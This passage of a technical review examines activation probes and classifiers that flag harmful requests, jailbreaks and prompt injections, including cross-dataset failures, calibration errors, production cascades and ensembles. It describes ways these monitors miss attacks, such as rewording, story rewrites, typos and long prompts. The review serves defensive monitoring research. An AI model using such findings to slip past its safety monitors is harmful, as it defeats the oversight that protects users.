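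### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a set of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other text the model reads. The benign ones include office emails and everyday instructions. The probe is a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activations at the last token of the user's message. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, then repeatedly trained the probe on 16 of the resulting 17 and tested it on the one left out.

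The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 on the left-out datasets taken together. For three other language models, it was at least 0.998 on familiar datasets and between 0.829 and 0.920 on left-out ones.

AUROC varied widely around the average, from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six datasets with both classes. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, but only 43% of those in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It caught 91% of AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, but HarmBench was in the training data for that test. When Fomin left both out of training, the share caught across the two fell from 71% to 45%. A dataset can be new to a probe without containing a new attack family, so tests on such datasets probably understate how much a new family reduces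 detection.

Changing the layer and token didn't remove the differences between datasets. Reading the activations four tokens later raised the share caught from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but cut it from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of injections in emails.

### What the thresholds imply about calibration

Fomin reports no ECE or Brier score for the left-out datasets, but the F1 scores give some information about calibration. On all left-out prompts together, the default threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 of 0.793, and the best threshold, 0.01, gave 0.848. Accuracy at the default threshold was 81.8%, which together with the F1 implies about 12,500 missed attacks and 6,600 false alarms at that threshold.

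If lowering the threshold to 0.01 caught every missed attack, an F1 of 0.848 would imply about 10,900 more false alarms, and 53% of the newly flagged prompts would be harmful. If it caught fewer, that percentage would have to be even higher. Prompts to which the probe gave a probability between 1% and 50% were therefore harmful more than half the time.

Prevalence can't explain this error, since 47% of the prompts are malicious and Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training. Platt scaling on more prompts from the training datasets wouldn't have corrected it. The probe's AUROC on such prompts was 0.997, so few low-scoring ones can have been harmful, and the fitted map would still have assigned low probabilities to low scores.

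Two individual datasets, BIPIA and deepset, have a best threshold of 0.01. BIPIA, which hides injections in emails, code and tables, is 95% malicious. Flagging everything therefore gives an F1 of 0.98, and a very low threshold would do well even with a calibrated probe. Deepset is only 37% malicious, so its result is better evidence that the probe scored attacks too low, although the dataset has just 546 prompts.

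The jayavibhav dataset is at the other extreme, with a best F1 threshold of 0.73. Raising a threshold improves F1 only if the harmful share of the prompts it stops flagging is less than half the current F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, fewer than half of the jayavibhav prompts with predicted probabilities between 50% and 73% were harmful. The same training recipe produced probabilities that were too low on one dataset and too high on another, so no single calibration map could have corrected both.

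### How dataset style shifts the scores

A probe's training data rarely vary in harmfulness alone. In Fomin's collection, six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so anything that identifies one of these eleven datasets also predicts the label. A logistic regression identified a prompt's source dataset from its activations 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The two probes in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) even separated two harmless collections from each other, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.87.

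A simple model shows what this does to a score. Let u be the average difference between the activations of a new dataset and those of the training data, for reasons unrelated to harm, such as length, formatting or tone. Every score on the new dataset then contains an extra term,

δ = w·u.

If the shift u is perpendicular to the probe's weights w, the scores don't change. Otherwise, harmful and benign scores all move by the same amount, δ = w·u. AUROC within the dataset stays the same because the differences between scores do. But the true logit at score s becomes a(s − δ) + b, while the frozen Platt map, with slope a and intercept b, still outputs a·s + b. The calibration slope therefore stays at 1, and the calibration intercept becomes −aδ.

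In the earlier Gaussian example, benign scores follow N(0, 1), harmful scores follow N(3, 1) and the calibration map gives log-odds of 3s − 4.5. A style offset of −1.5 leaves AUROC at 0.983 but lowers the share of attacks caught at a threshold of 1.5 from 93% to 50%, and the map then understates the odds of harm by a factor of 90. With an offset of +1.5, the map overstates the odds by the same factor, and the threshold catches 99.9% of attacks but blocks half of all benign inputs. A label shift would also change the correct intercept, but it would not change either error rate at a fixed threshold.

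Offsets also lower an AUROC pooled over several datasets. If half the inputs have an offset of −1.5 and half have +1.5, the pooled AUROC is 0.87, even though the ranking within each half is as good as before. Fomin's 0.912 may therefore reflect both poor ranking and displaced scores. In *Latent Undertow*, a later study of 29 datasets, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) report both the mean AUROC within datasets and the pooled AUROC. For a small neural network that averages over all tokens, the mean was 0.844 and the pooled AUROC was 0.747, and they conclude that its scores are not comparable across datasets. The gap was much smaller for the linear probe (0.814 against 0.796), though pooling also gives large datasets more weight.

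Fomin tried to remove the style signal by deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset. This raised the share of attacks caught on LLMail by 21 percentage points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect on average. The 16 dataset-identifying directions evidently affected whether a new dataset's scores fell above or below the threshold. Deleting them also lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, so they carried some information about harm as well.

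Six other standard remedies did little better. Fomin trained the probe against a second classifier trained to predict the dataset, reweighted the datasets by size in two ways, balanced the attack categories, balanced the classes, and, on a different language model, switched off features that seemed specific to particular datasets. Accuracy on left-out datasets changed by between −1.0 and +0.7 points. None of these methods uses data from the new dataset, so none could have measured its offset.

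One result counts against a simple version of the style explanation. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable features, Fomin also found that 14 of the top 50 features had weights that depended heavily on which datasets were in the training data. Removing these 14 lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin concludes that other features can take over their role and doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the poor generalisation.

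### Wording and format

Controlled rewriting gives clearer evidence that probes react to form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmful and ordinary prompts, then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of the harmful prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless prompts in a different style, the probes flagged at most 17% of those tested. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

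The same probes missed most attacks from new sources. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and one of two sets of harmful prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but they caught only 0% to 31% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of AdvBench. A likely reason is that one of the harmful training sets consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench mostly contain commands. A probe that has partly learned to tell questions from commands will classify a harmful command as benign. The probes trained on the harmful questions did worst, which is consistent with this explanation.

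These tests don't show whether the ranking failed or only the scores shifted, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy at one threshold, on test sets with a single class, and no AUROC. A probe that flags 1% of AdvBench prompts could still rank every AdvBench prompt above every benign one. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the language models themselves classified at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly.

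Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested the probes' ranking and their threshold separately. They recorded six language models working as agents in simulated office, banking, chat and travel applications, and compared each injected message with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. In applications that were not in the training data, standard probes ranked the attack above its twin with a median AUROC of 0.90, but at a threshold of 0.5 they also flagged a median of 70% of the clean twins.

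The training data was part of the cause. The negative examples came from other moments of the same conversations, so position in the conversation and text length were enough to separate the classes. A classifier that used seven such statistics and had no access to the model reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. How the probe was fitted also mattered, since a regularised logistic regression trained on the same data flagged only 39% of the clean twins in new applications. When Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless text in the attack's format to that probe's training data, the rate fell to 6%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.92.

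However, the new probes gave lower scores overall in unfamiliar applications. At a threshold of 0.5, they flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 89% for the same classifier without the added data and 95% for the standard probes. They still ranked these attacks above the clean twins better than the standard probes did (0.85 against 0.78). Despite the better ranking, a frozen calibration map would also have understated the danger because the scores were lower.

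### Missed attacks and blocked users

An offset towards "benign" lets attacks through, while an offset towards "harmful" blocks ordinary users. The direction of the offset on a new dataset can depend on the other training data. David and colleagues used the same language model, layer and token as Fomin, but they used more datasets and fitted the linear probe differently. The table compares the two probes at a threshold of 0.5 on datasets left out of training.

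| Left-out dataset | Fomin | David and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks caught** | | |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 43% | 43% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 91% | 96% |
| Yanismiraoui (multilingual attacks) | 56% | 56% |
| LLMail (injections in emails) | 71% | 79% |
| InjecAgent (injections in tool output) | 99% | 100% |
| **Benign prompts flagged** | | |
| Dolly (instructions) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
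| Enron (office emails) | 17% | 26% |
| OpenOrca (reasoning tasks) | 2% | 39% |
| xLAM (tool use) | not tested | 93% |
| APIGen-MT (tool use in dialogues) | not tested | 99.6% |

Most results are similar in the two studies, but the false-alarm rate on OpenOrca is 2% in Fomin's test and 39% in the other. An operator whose traffic resembled OpenOrca could have concluded from the 2% result that the threshold was safe.

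David and colleagues' probe had the best recall in the table, catching every attack in InjecAgent, but it also flagged nearly all harmless tool use, so it may have been responding to the format. Three of the four other probe designs they tried show the same link between catching attacks and flagging harmless tool use. The one that caught 90% of InjecAgent flagged 78% of xLAM, and the two that flagged less than 1% of xLAM caught only 56% and 7% of InjecAgent. The fourth, the token-averaging network, flagged almost all of xLAM but caught only 36% of InjecAgent. High recall on a dataset that contains only attacks is therefore weak evidence that a probe has recognised them.

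Rewording prompts can also raise their scores. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets a probe's threshold so that it flags about 1% of familiar harmless prompts. On reworded prompts, the probe then flagged 79% of the jailbreaks that the language model had answered, but also 35% of the harmless prompts reworded in the same way. In Luo and colleagues' test on WildJailbreak, by contrast, a threshold set for 1% false alarms was far too strict. It is therefore hard to predict whether a threshold will be too loose or too strict just from knowing that the new prompts are jailbreaks.

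Moving the threshold doesn't always help. For each of the seven left-out datasets with both classes, David and colleagues used the labels to set the threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate. The linear probe caught 39% of attacks on average, compared with 97% on familiar datasets. It caught 93.5% on one dataset and 2.4% on BIPIA. A uniform shift in scores alone can't explain these losses, because choosing a separate threshold for each dataset already corrects for it.

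Even typing errors can damage the part of the ranking that matters at a strict threshold. David and colleagues added an average of 3.3 small errors, such as a neighbouring key or a missing full stop, near the end of each prompt in an otherwise unchanged dataset. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, even with the threshold reset for the mistyped prompts. Most scores hardly moved, but one malicious prompt in 20 lost at least 0.49 on the probability scale. This probe used a single token right after the errors, while probes that combined all the tokens of the message lost at most half a percentage point.

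### A new dataset compared with a new language model

Tsatsos changed the dataset and the language model separately. He trained probes on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, and tested them on OR-Bench, which has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful. He also applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the developer's own chat model.

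| Base model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic flagged at 0.5 | Benign but alarming flagged at 0.5 | Toxic flagged at XSTest's 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 34% |

Changing the dataset lowered AUROC by 0.09 to 0.24. Changing the model altered it by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. Part of the dataset effect arises because OR-Bench's benign prompts are hard to classify, since the same probes separated its toxic prompts from ordinary Alpaca instructions with AUROCs of at least 0.944.

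The probabilities were also poor on OR-Bench. Based on the shares in the table, only 45% to 58% of the prompts with a stated probability above 50% were toxic. OR-Bench has a smaller share of harmful prompts than XSTest, but adjusting for that only raises the range to between 57% and 69%. If the average stated probability for these prompts is above that range, the probabilities are overconfident. This is likely for a probe with thousands of weights trained on 450 prompts.

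The last column exaggerates how badly thresholds transfer, because Tsatsos almost certainly set the threshold on the prompts used for training, whose scores are too extreme. The threshold catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but far fewer toxic prompts than the default of 0.5 does, so it must be higher than 0.5. More than 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts therefore scored above 0.5, which is unlikely for prompts the probe hadn't seen, given the AUROCs on held-out XSTest prompts. Some of the drop from 90% to between 19% and 34% thus comes from overfitting, and a threshold or calibration map fitted on held-out XSTest prompts would avoid that part.

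The default threshold doesn't have this problem, and changing the model did affect the results at that threshold. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek-R1 successors. Since AUROC hardly changed, the scores of toxic prompts must have risen too, as they would with a positive offset. An auditor who checked only AUROC would conclude that the probe could be reused unchanged, and would then block many more ordinary users.

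The ranking degraded less than the size of the change in the model suggests. The rotations of 30 to 35 degrees in the DeepSeek-R1 successors should have left 82% to 86% of the distance between the classes, according to the cosine relation from the Gaussian example, but the transferred probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

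Recalibrating is also easier after a change of model than after a change of dataset. The labels on the old calibration prompts still apply, so an operator can run those prompts through the new model and refit the calibration map without labelling new ones.

### Random noise as a stand-in for drift

The most alarming figures on model changes come from simulated drift. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic online comments from a language model's embeddings, then added noise to the embeddings. Luo and colleagues cite this experiment, in which AUROC fell to chance but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Under the strongest noise, ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.226.

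The noise was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues state. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1 degree, or 2% of an embedding's length. But 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and the embeddings have length 1 and 896 coordinates. The noise vector therefore has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which rotates a typical embedding by about 31 degrees.

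Real updates can be that large, but they have a different structure. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rotated a prompt's activations by 16 to 38 degrees on average, depending on the model, but the probes' AUROC barely changed. Retraining a model changes the activations of similar prompts in similar ways, whereas Sahoo and colleagues drew fresh noise for every comment, which scrambles the order of the scores. Their classifier also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so equal noise in every coordinate has the greatest effect on coordinates that normally vary little.

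Their own formulas don't explain the collapse. They estimate a typical score size of 1 and a noise variance of 0.36. That noise would change the sign of such a score only about 5% of the time, far too rarely to reduce the classifier to guessing. They also report a collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. A fixed vector shifts all linear scores by the same amount, and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards should make little difference, so the ranking of scores should have stayed nearly the same. They concede in an appendix that their simulation may not reflect real model updates.

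The finding about confidence is more credible than the size of the collapse. Noise along the probe's weights moves some scores towards zero and others away from it, so it can destroy the ranking without making the probabilities less extreme on average. The classifier had an average confidence of 0.73 and an accuracy of 52%, so it was overconfident by about 21 percentage points. An operator who watched only average confidence would have seen a drop of 12 points, which could equally come from a harmless change in the mix of comments.

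## Deployed systems: how probe scores are used and how traffic changes

A badly fitted calibration map does not harm a filter that uses only the order of the scores. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have all described probes built for production, and all three set cut-offs in ways that depend only on this order. This avoids the calibration problem, but a cut-off chosen on one kind of traffic still has to work on another.

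### Decisions that do not depend on the map

Suppose an operator sorts 100,000 benign prompts by raw score and sets the cut-off t at the 1,000th highest score, so that the filter flags 1% of them. If the operator then fits Platt scaling with a positive slope a and sets a new cut-off the same way on the calibrated probabilities, the prompts keep their order, so the 1,000th highest is the same prompt. The filter therefore flags the same inputs with or without Platt scaling, on this traffic and on any other, even if the intercept b is off by 5 or a is off by a factor of 10.

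Isotonic regression can change the decisions slightly, because prompts on the same step share a score and the operator has to flag all of them or none. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* with language models that rate text in whole numbers from 0 to 100. With a cut-off meant to flag at most 1% of 3,846 benign sessions, one of these models flagged only 23. Reflection AI's probe, which has a continuous score, flagged 38, the most the limit allowed.

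The calibration map is also irrelevant when an operator picks the cut-off by counting errors on labelled data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) do this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose the cut-off that minimises a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 on the share of ordinary prompts flagged and 5 on the share of attacks missed.

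These weights rest on an unstated assumption about how common attacks are. Minimising the sum means flagging a score when it is at least 10 times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a prompt at the cut-off has about a 1% chance of being an attack, which suits an operator who considers a missed attack about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, the same cut-off suits only an operator who considers a missed attack about 10,000 times as bad.

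### Decisions that use the probability

Let c_FP be the cost of refusing a harmless request and c_FN the cost of answering a harmful one. Refusing a request whose probability of harm is p costs (1 − p)·c_FP on average, and answering it costs p·c_FN. The operator should therefore refuse when

p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

The 5% rule in the earlier examples corresponds to losses of 1 and 19 for the two kinds of error. The cut-off depends only on these losses, so the procedure does not correct for a wrong calibration map.

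A wrong calibration map can do more damage when the operator sends requests with mid-range probabilities to a second check. In the Gaussian example, with the original attack family and a map fitted on data that were half harmful, suppose the service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It answers requests with probabilities below 5%, refuses those above 95% and sends the rest to a larger language model.

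| Among a million requests | Frozen map | Map corrected for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores in the middle band | 0.52 to 2.48 | 2.82 to 4.78 |
| Requests sent to the second check | 296,000 | 2,900 |
| Harmless requests refused automatically | 6,500 | 1 |
| Harmful requests refused automatically | 698 | 37 |
| Harmful requests answered without a check | 7 | 429 |

The frozen map sends about 100 times as many requests to the second check as the corrected map does. More than 90% of the requests it refuses automatically are harmless, although it gives each of them at least a 95% probability of harm. It lets fewer harmful requests through, but only because a request it rates at 5% has a true probability of harm of about 0.005%. An operator with the corrected map could get the same protection by lowering the 5% bound, and would know in advance how many more requests would go to the second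 check.

The third use is combining the probe with another signal, for instance by averaging logits:

z = w·z_probe + (1 − w)·z_other.

If the operator sets the cut-off on z as a benign quantile, an error in Platt's b has no effect, because it adds the same constant to every z. An error in a does have an effect, because it changes the probe's share of the total weight. If the weights are equal, doubling the probe's logits raises its share from half to two thirds. A slope of 0.51, the value inferred above for Luo and colleagues' map, would cut a probe's share from 55% to 38%.

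### Staged checks in production

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has two stages. The first is a linear probe like the one described earlier. Training averages the probe's logits over 16 tokens, but in deployment Anthropic uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into a running value and so needs only one stored number. When the smoothed score passes a cut-off, the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

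Anthropic tested the system on a month of production traffic from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. A score above the first cut-off is therefore weak evidence of harm, which is acceptable because it only triggers a second check. The two stages needed about a fortieth of the computation of running a single classifier on every exchange. In earlier work, Anthropic had found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation.

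The mixing weights are the part of this design that depends on the scale of the scores. In the experiments behind it, Anthropic chose the weight for each pair of classifiers by how well the pair performed on a test set of jailbreaks, and found that equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier. A weight chosen this way compensates for any error in the probe's scale on those jailbreaks. If a new attack family compressed the probe's logits but not the classifier's, the probe would count for less than intended, and changing the cut-off would not correct this. Another reason not to read the logits as log-odds of harm is that the training labels in these experiments were probabilities from a larger fine-tuned classifier, so even a perfect fit would only reproduce that classifier's estimates.

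Google DeepMind's cascade uses two cut-offs on the probe score. The probe alone classifies prompts that score below the lower cut-off or above the upper one, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. But the error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues found the best-performing pairs of cut-offs by trying many on the test data.

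Sending middle-band scores to Flash helps only if the probe's mistakes fall inside that band. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 8.6% of plain short attacks but 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 21% of the rewritten attacks. A rewritten attack that scores below the lower cut-off never reaches Flash, even if Flash would have detected it.

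*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also pairs probes, here on Llama-3.3-70B, with monitors that need more compute. It examines calibration and finds uneven results across datasets, as described earlier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no ECE or Brier score, and neither does the main text on the Gemini probes. Alfano and colleagues use "calibration" to mean setting cut-offs on raw scores, without applying a sigmoid. Public accounts of these production probes therefore give no direct evidence on whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm.

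### Cut-offs on different traffic

Published error rates show how well cut-offs transfer. Anthropic set the cut-offs of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In their first week of production, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic. These rates are reassuringly low, but both systems used fine-tuned language models, not probes. When Anthropic set a probe's cut-off to the same 0.1% on WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did.

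Reflection AI reports more detailed results for its probe, a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters that reads one layer of the company's Beam model and updates its score at every token. Alfano and colleagues trained it on over a million labelled chunks of conversations in which an AI agent uses software tools. They set the score cut-offs to flag at most 1% or 5% of benign validation sessions, then kept them fixed.

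| Benign test data | Flagged at the 1% cut-off | Flagged at the 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (real coding sessions) | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Synthetic red-teaming sessions | 0.21% | 2.5% |
| CyberSecEval (single security requests) | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Deployment data | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Handshake (bought from a vendor) | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan (bought from a vendor) | 1.8% | 19.3% |

On the full main test set, the 5% cut-off flagged 5.4% of benign sessions and caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. The false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%, but the test set has almost the same mix of sources as the validation set. Across the individual sources in the table, the rate varies by a factor of 34. The highest rate is imprecise, since the percentages imply that it reflects 11 false alarms among only 57 benign sessions. Without that source, the rate still varies by a factor of 17. On SWE-chat, the cut-off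 erred in the same direction as Luo and colleagues' 1% cut-off did on WildJailbreak.

An operator can set a separate cut-off for each group it can recognise. Alfano and colleagues do this for users' requests and the model's replies, because benign text scores differently in the two roles. The method doesn't help when the operator can't tell which group an input belongs to, or when a group is new.

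Prompt length causes another shift. Kramár and colleagues trained their main probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, because a short harmful request hardly changes the average over a large body of code. A linear probe that takes the highest smoothed score missed only 1.7% of the long attacks. However, it flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.0% of short ones.

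The second failure occurs because the system uses the maximum score, and a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high one. If 1,000-token passages were independent and each had a 1% chance of crossing the cut-off, a benign prompt of 10,000 tokens would cross it about 10% of the time and one of 100,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Real passages are correlated, so the false-positive rate grows more slowly with length.

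The selected Gemini probe takes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. A calibration map depends only on the score, so it could not have achieved these error rates with either linear probe.

### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

All these tests compare datasets without regard to time. To measure how a detector's performance changes over the months, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) orders 19,650 benign prompts from WildChat and 3,900 jailbreaks by date, from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums, with their dates, and the other 3,000 are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 reusable jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them, drew ten a day, and filled them with different harmful requests. Half the draws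 favoured templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users.

Their main detector is a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter language model that reads the prompt's text. When trained on the first month's data and not retrained, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They compared it with detectors retrained every week, either on human labels or on the previous detector's predictions.

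| Jailbreaks caught | Trained once | Retrained weekly on human labels | Retrained weekly on its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, 0.1% false alarms | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Fine-tuned model, 1% false alarms | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Frozen model with a trained classification head, 1% false alarms | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

The last row is the closest to a probe, because only the final classifier learns. Human labels repaired almost all of the loss, while the detector's own labels made it slightly worse. The drop from 96.4% to 95.6% comes from one run and could be chance, because the fine-tuned baseline's results varied by about two points. The gap between 95.6% and 99.9% is less likely to be chance, and suggests that a probe needs fresh human labels to stay accurate as traffic changes.

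Self-labelling also needs enough human labels at the start. When the fine-tuned detector began with one week of human labels instead of a month, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-alarm rate with weekly retraining on its own labels, compared with 99.8% of jailbreaks with retraining on human labels.

The table holds the false-alarm rate fixed, so it mainly measures ranking near a strict cut-off. Piet and colleagues also tracked the lowest score that the fixed detector gave any jailbreak each day. This minimum fell gradually, so a calibration map frozen in the first month would probably have understated the danger of low-scoring prompts more and more. The benchmark's high share of jailbreaks would cause the opposite error on ordinary traffic. Piet and colleagues found only 54 jailbreaks in their WildChat sample, so a map fitted to the benchmark's mix would overstate the odds of an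 attack there by a factor of about 70.

The drift in this benchmark is mild because popular templates resemble one another and the simulated attackers don't react to the detector. On two families of machine-generated attacks absent from the data, the self-trained detector caught only 9% and 12% of prompts. A slower method, which tests whether the suspicious part of a prompt also makes a model answer other harmful questions, caught 40% and 59%.

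### Missing labels and uncounted attacks

A developer can count the exchanges a system refused, but not the harmful ones it let through. Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate is consistent with either near-perfect or poor recall. The 54 jailbreaks found in WildChat are a minimum, because Piet and colleagues inspected only prompts to which a test model had given a toxic reply.

A random check can find no harm even when the filter misses many attacks. If an operator reviews 3,000 randomly chosen exchanges that the filter passed and finds nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on the share of passed exchanges that are harmful is about 0.1%. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that could still mean about 1,000 missed attacks a day. Reviewing only flagged exchanges takes less work, but it shows how often exchanges are harmful only for scores above the cut-off.

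In red-teaming, people try to break a system on purpose. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's production system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. This shows that successful attacks are hard to find, but not how common they are in traffic or what scores they receive. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, and estimate that their probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt its attacks.

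Labels can also be missing where calibration matters most. In Reflection AI's data, a language model labels each chunk by working through a series of policy questions, and the chunk stays unlabelled if the possible answers lead to different verdicts. The evaluation therefore excludes these ambiguous chunks, for which a probability near 50% would be most useful. Refitting a calibration map on new traffic also requires harmful examples with low scores, which a review of flagged exchanges never finds.

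## Experiments with ensembles of probes and networks

A frozen calibration map's output depends only on the probe's score, so it can't separate an attack from a benign input with the same score. An ensemble can sometimes separate them, because its members may score the same input differently. Deep ensembles beat temperature scaling under most of the image shifts in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark. An ensemble of probes can gain as much only if the probes' errors differ as much as those of separately trained networks.

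### What averaging does to confidence

Suppose three probes score a prompt with logits of 4, 4 and −1. Their probabilities of harm are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.27, which average 0.74, so one low score makes the ensemble much less confident than the other two probes. But if a new attack moves all three logits to −4, every probe gives 0.02, and the average is also 0.02. An operator who refuses prompts scoring above 0.05 would let this one through.

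Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive the size of this effect for two classes. They measure overconfidence as the Brier score minus the average of p(1 − p), which is the Brier score the probabilities would have if they were correct. The difference is zero for a calibrated classifier and positive for an overconfident one. For K members with equal weight,

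overconfidence of the average = average overconfidence − (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²].

The last term is never negative, so averaging lowers confidence whenever members disagree. This improves calibration if the members were overconfident and worsens it if they were already calibrated or underconfident.

The ensemble's Brier score is never worse than the average of its members' scores. It is lower by the mean squared difference between the members' probabilities and the ensemble's, which is 0.11 in the example with logits of 4, 4 and −1.

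Averaging the logits instead gives 2.33, or a probability of 0.91, which is a more confident prediction. For linear probes on the same activations, averaging logits is equivalent to using a single linear probe with the average weights, whereas averaging probabilities is not. Far from the training data, where each probe's output approaches 0 or 1, the average probability approaches the share of probes that classify the input as harmful.

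However, counting ensemble members' votes is a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for estimating uncertainty, tests a measure that is zero whenever all members favour the same class. The measure barely separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs because the members agreed on most inputs of both kinds.

### Why linear probes tend to agree

Retraining a probe on the same data adds no diversity, because logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights has only one best solution. Training each probe on a different random sample of the prompts produces different weights, but all the probes are insensitive to some of the same changes in the activations. With this penalty, the best weight vector is always a combination of the training activations, because any other component would increase the penalty without changing any training score.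 The 450 prompts in Tsatsos's experiment cover at most 450 of the 4,096 dimensions, so every resampled probe has a weight of exactly zero in the remaining 3,646 or more. If an attack changes the activations only in those dimensions, no probe's score changes, and the probes agree as closely as before.

Where the weights do differ, the errors still overlap. If each of M scores has variance v and each pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

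v·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

Five members with a correlation of 0.9 remove only 8% of the variance, while five with a correlation of 0.5 remove 40%.

In the earlier Gaussian example, benign scores average 0, old attacks 3 and new attacks 1.5, with a variance of 1 for each probe. Suppose the new attacks lower every probe's average score equally, and the operator averages the probes' raw scores and fits Platt scaling to that average on source data.

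| On the new attack family | One probe | Five probes, correlation 0.9 | Five probes, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.915 |
| Attacks caught at a score of 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Benign inputs flagged at 1.5 | 6.7% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Calibration slope of the frozen map | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True rate of harm where the map gives 50% | 75% | 77% | 87% |

The ensemble improves the ranking but not the recall at the old threshold, and near that threshold its frozen calibration map is less accurate than a single probe's. Averaging the five probes makes the source classes easier to separate, so Platt scaling fits a steeper curve, which amplifies an error that all five share.

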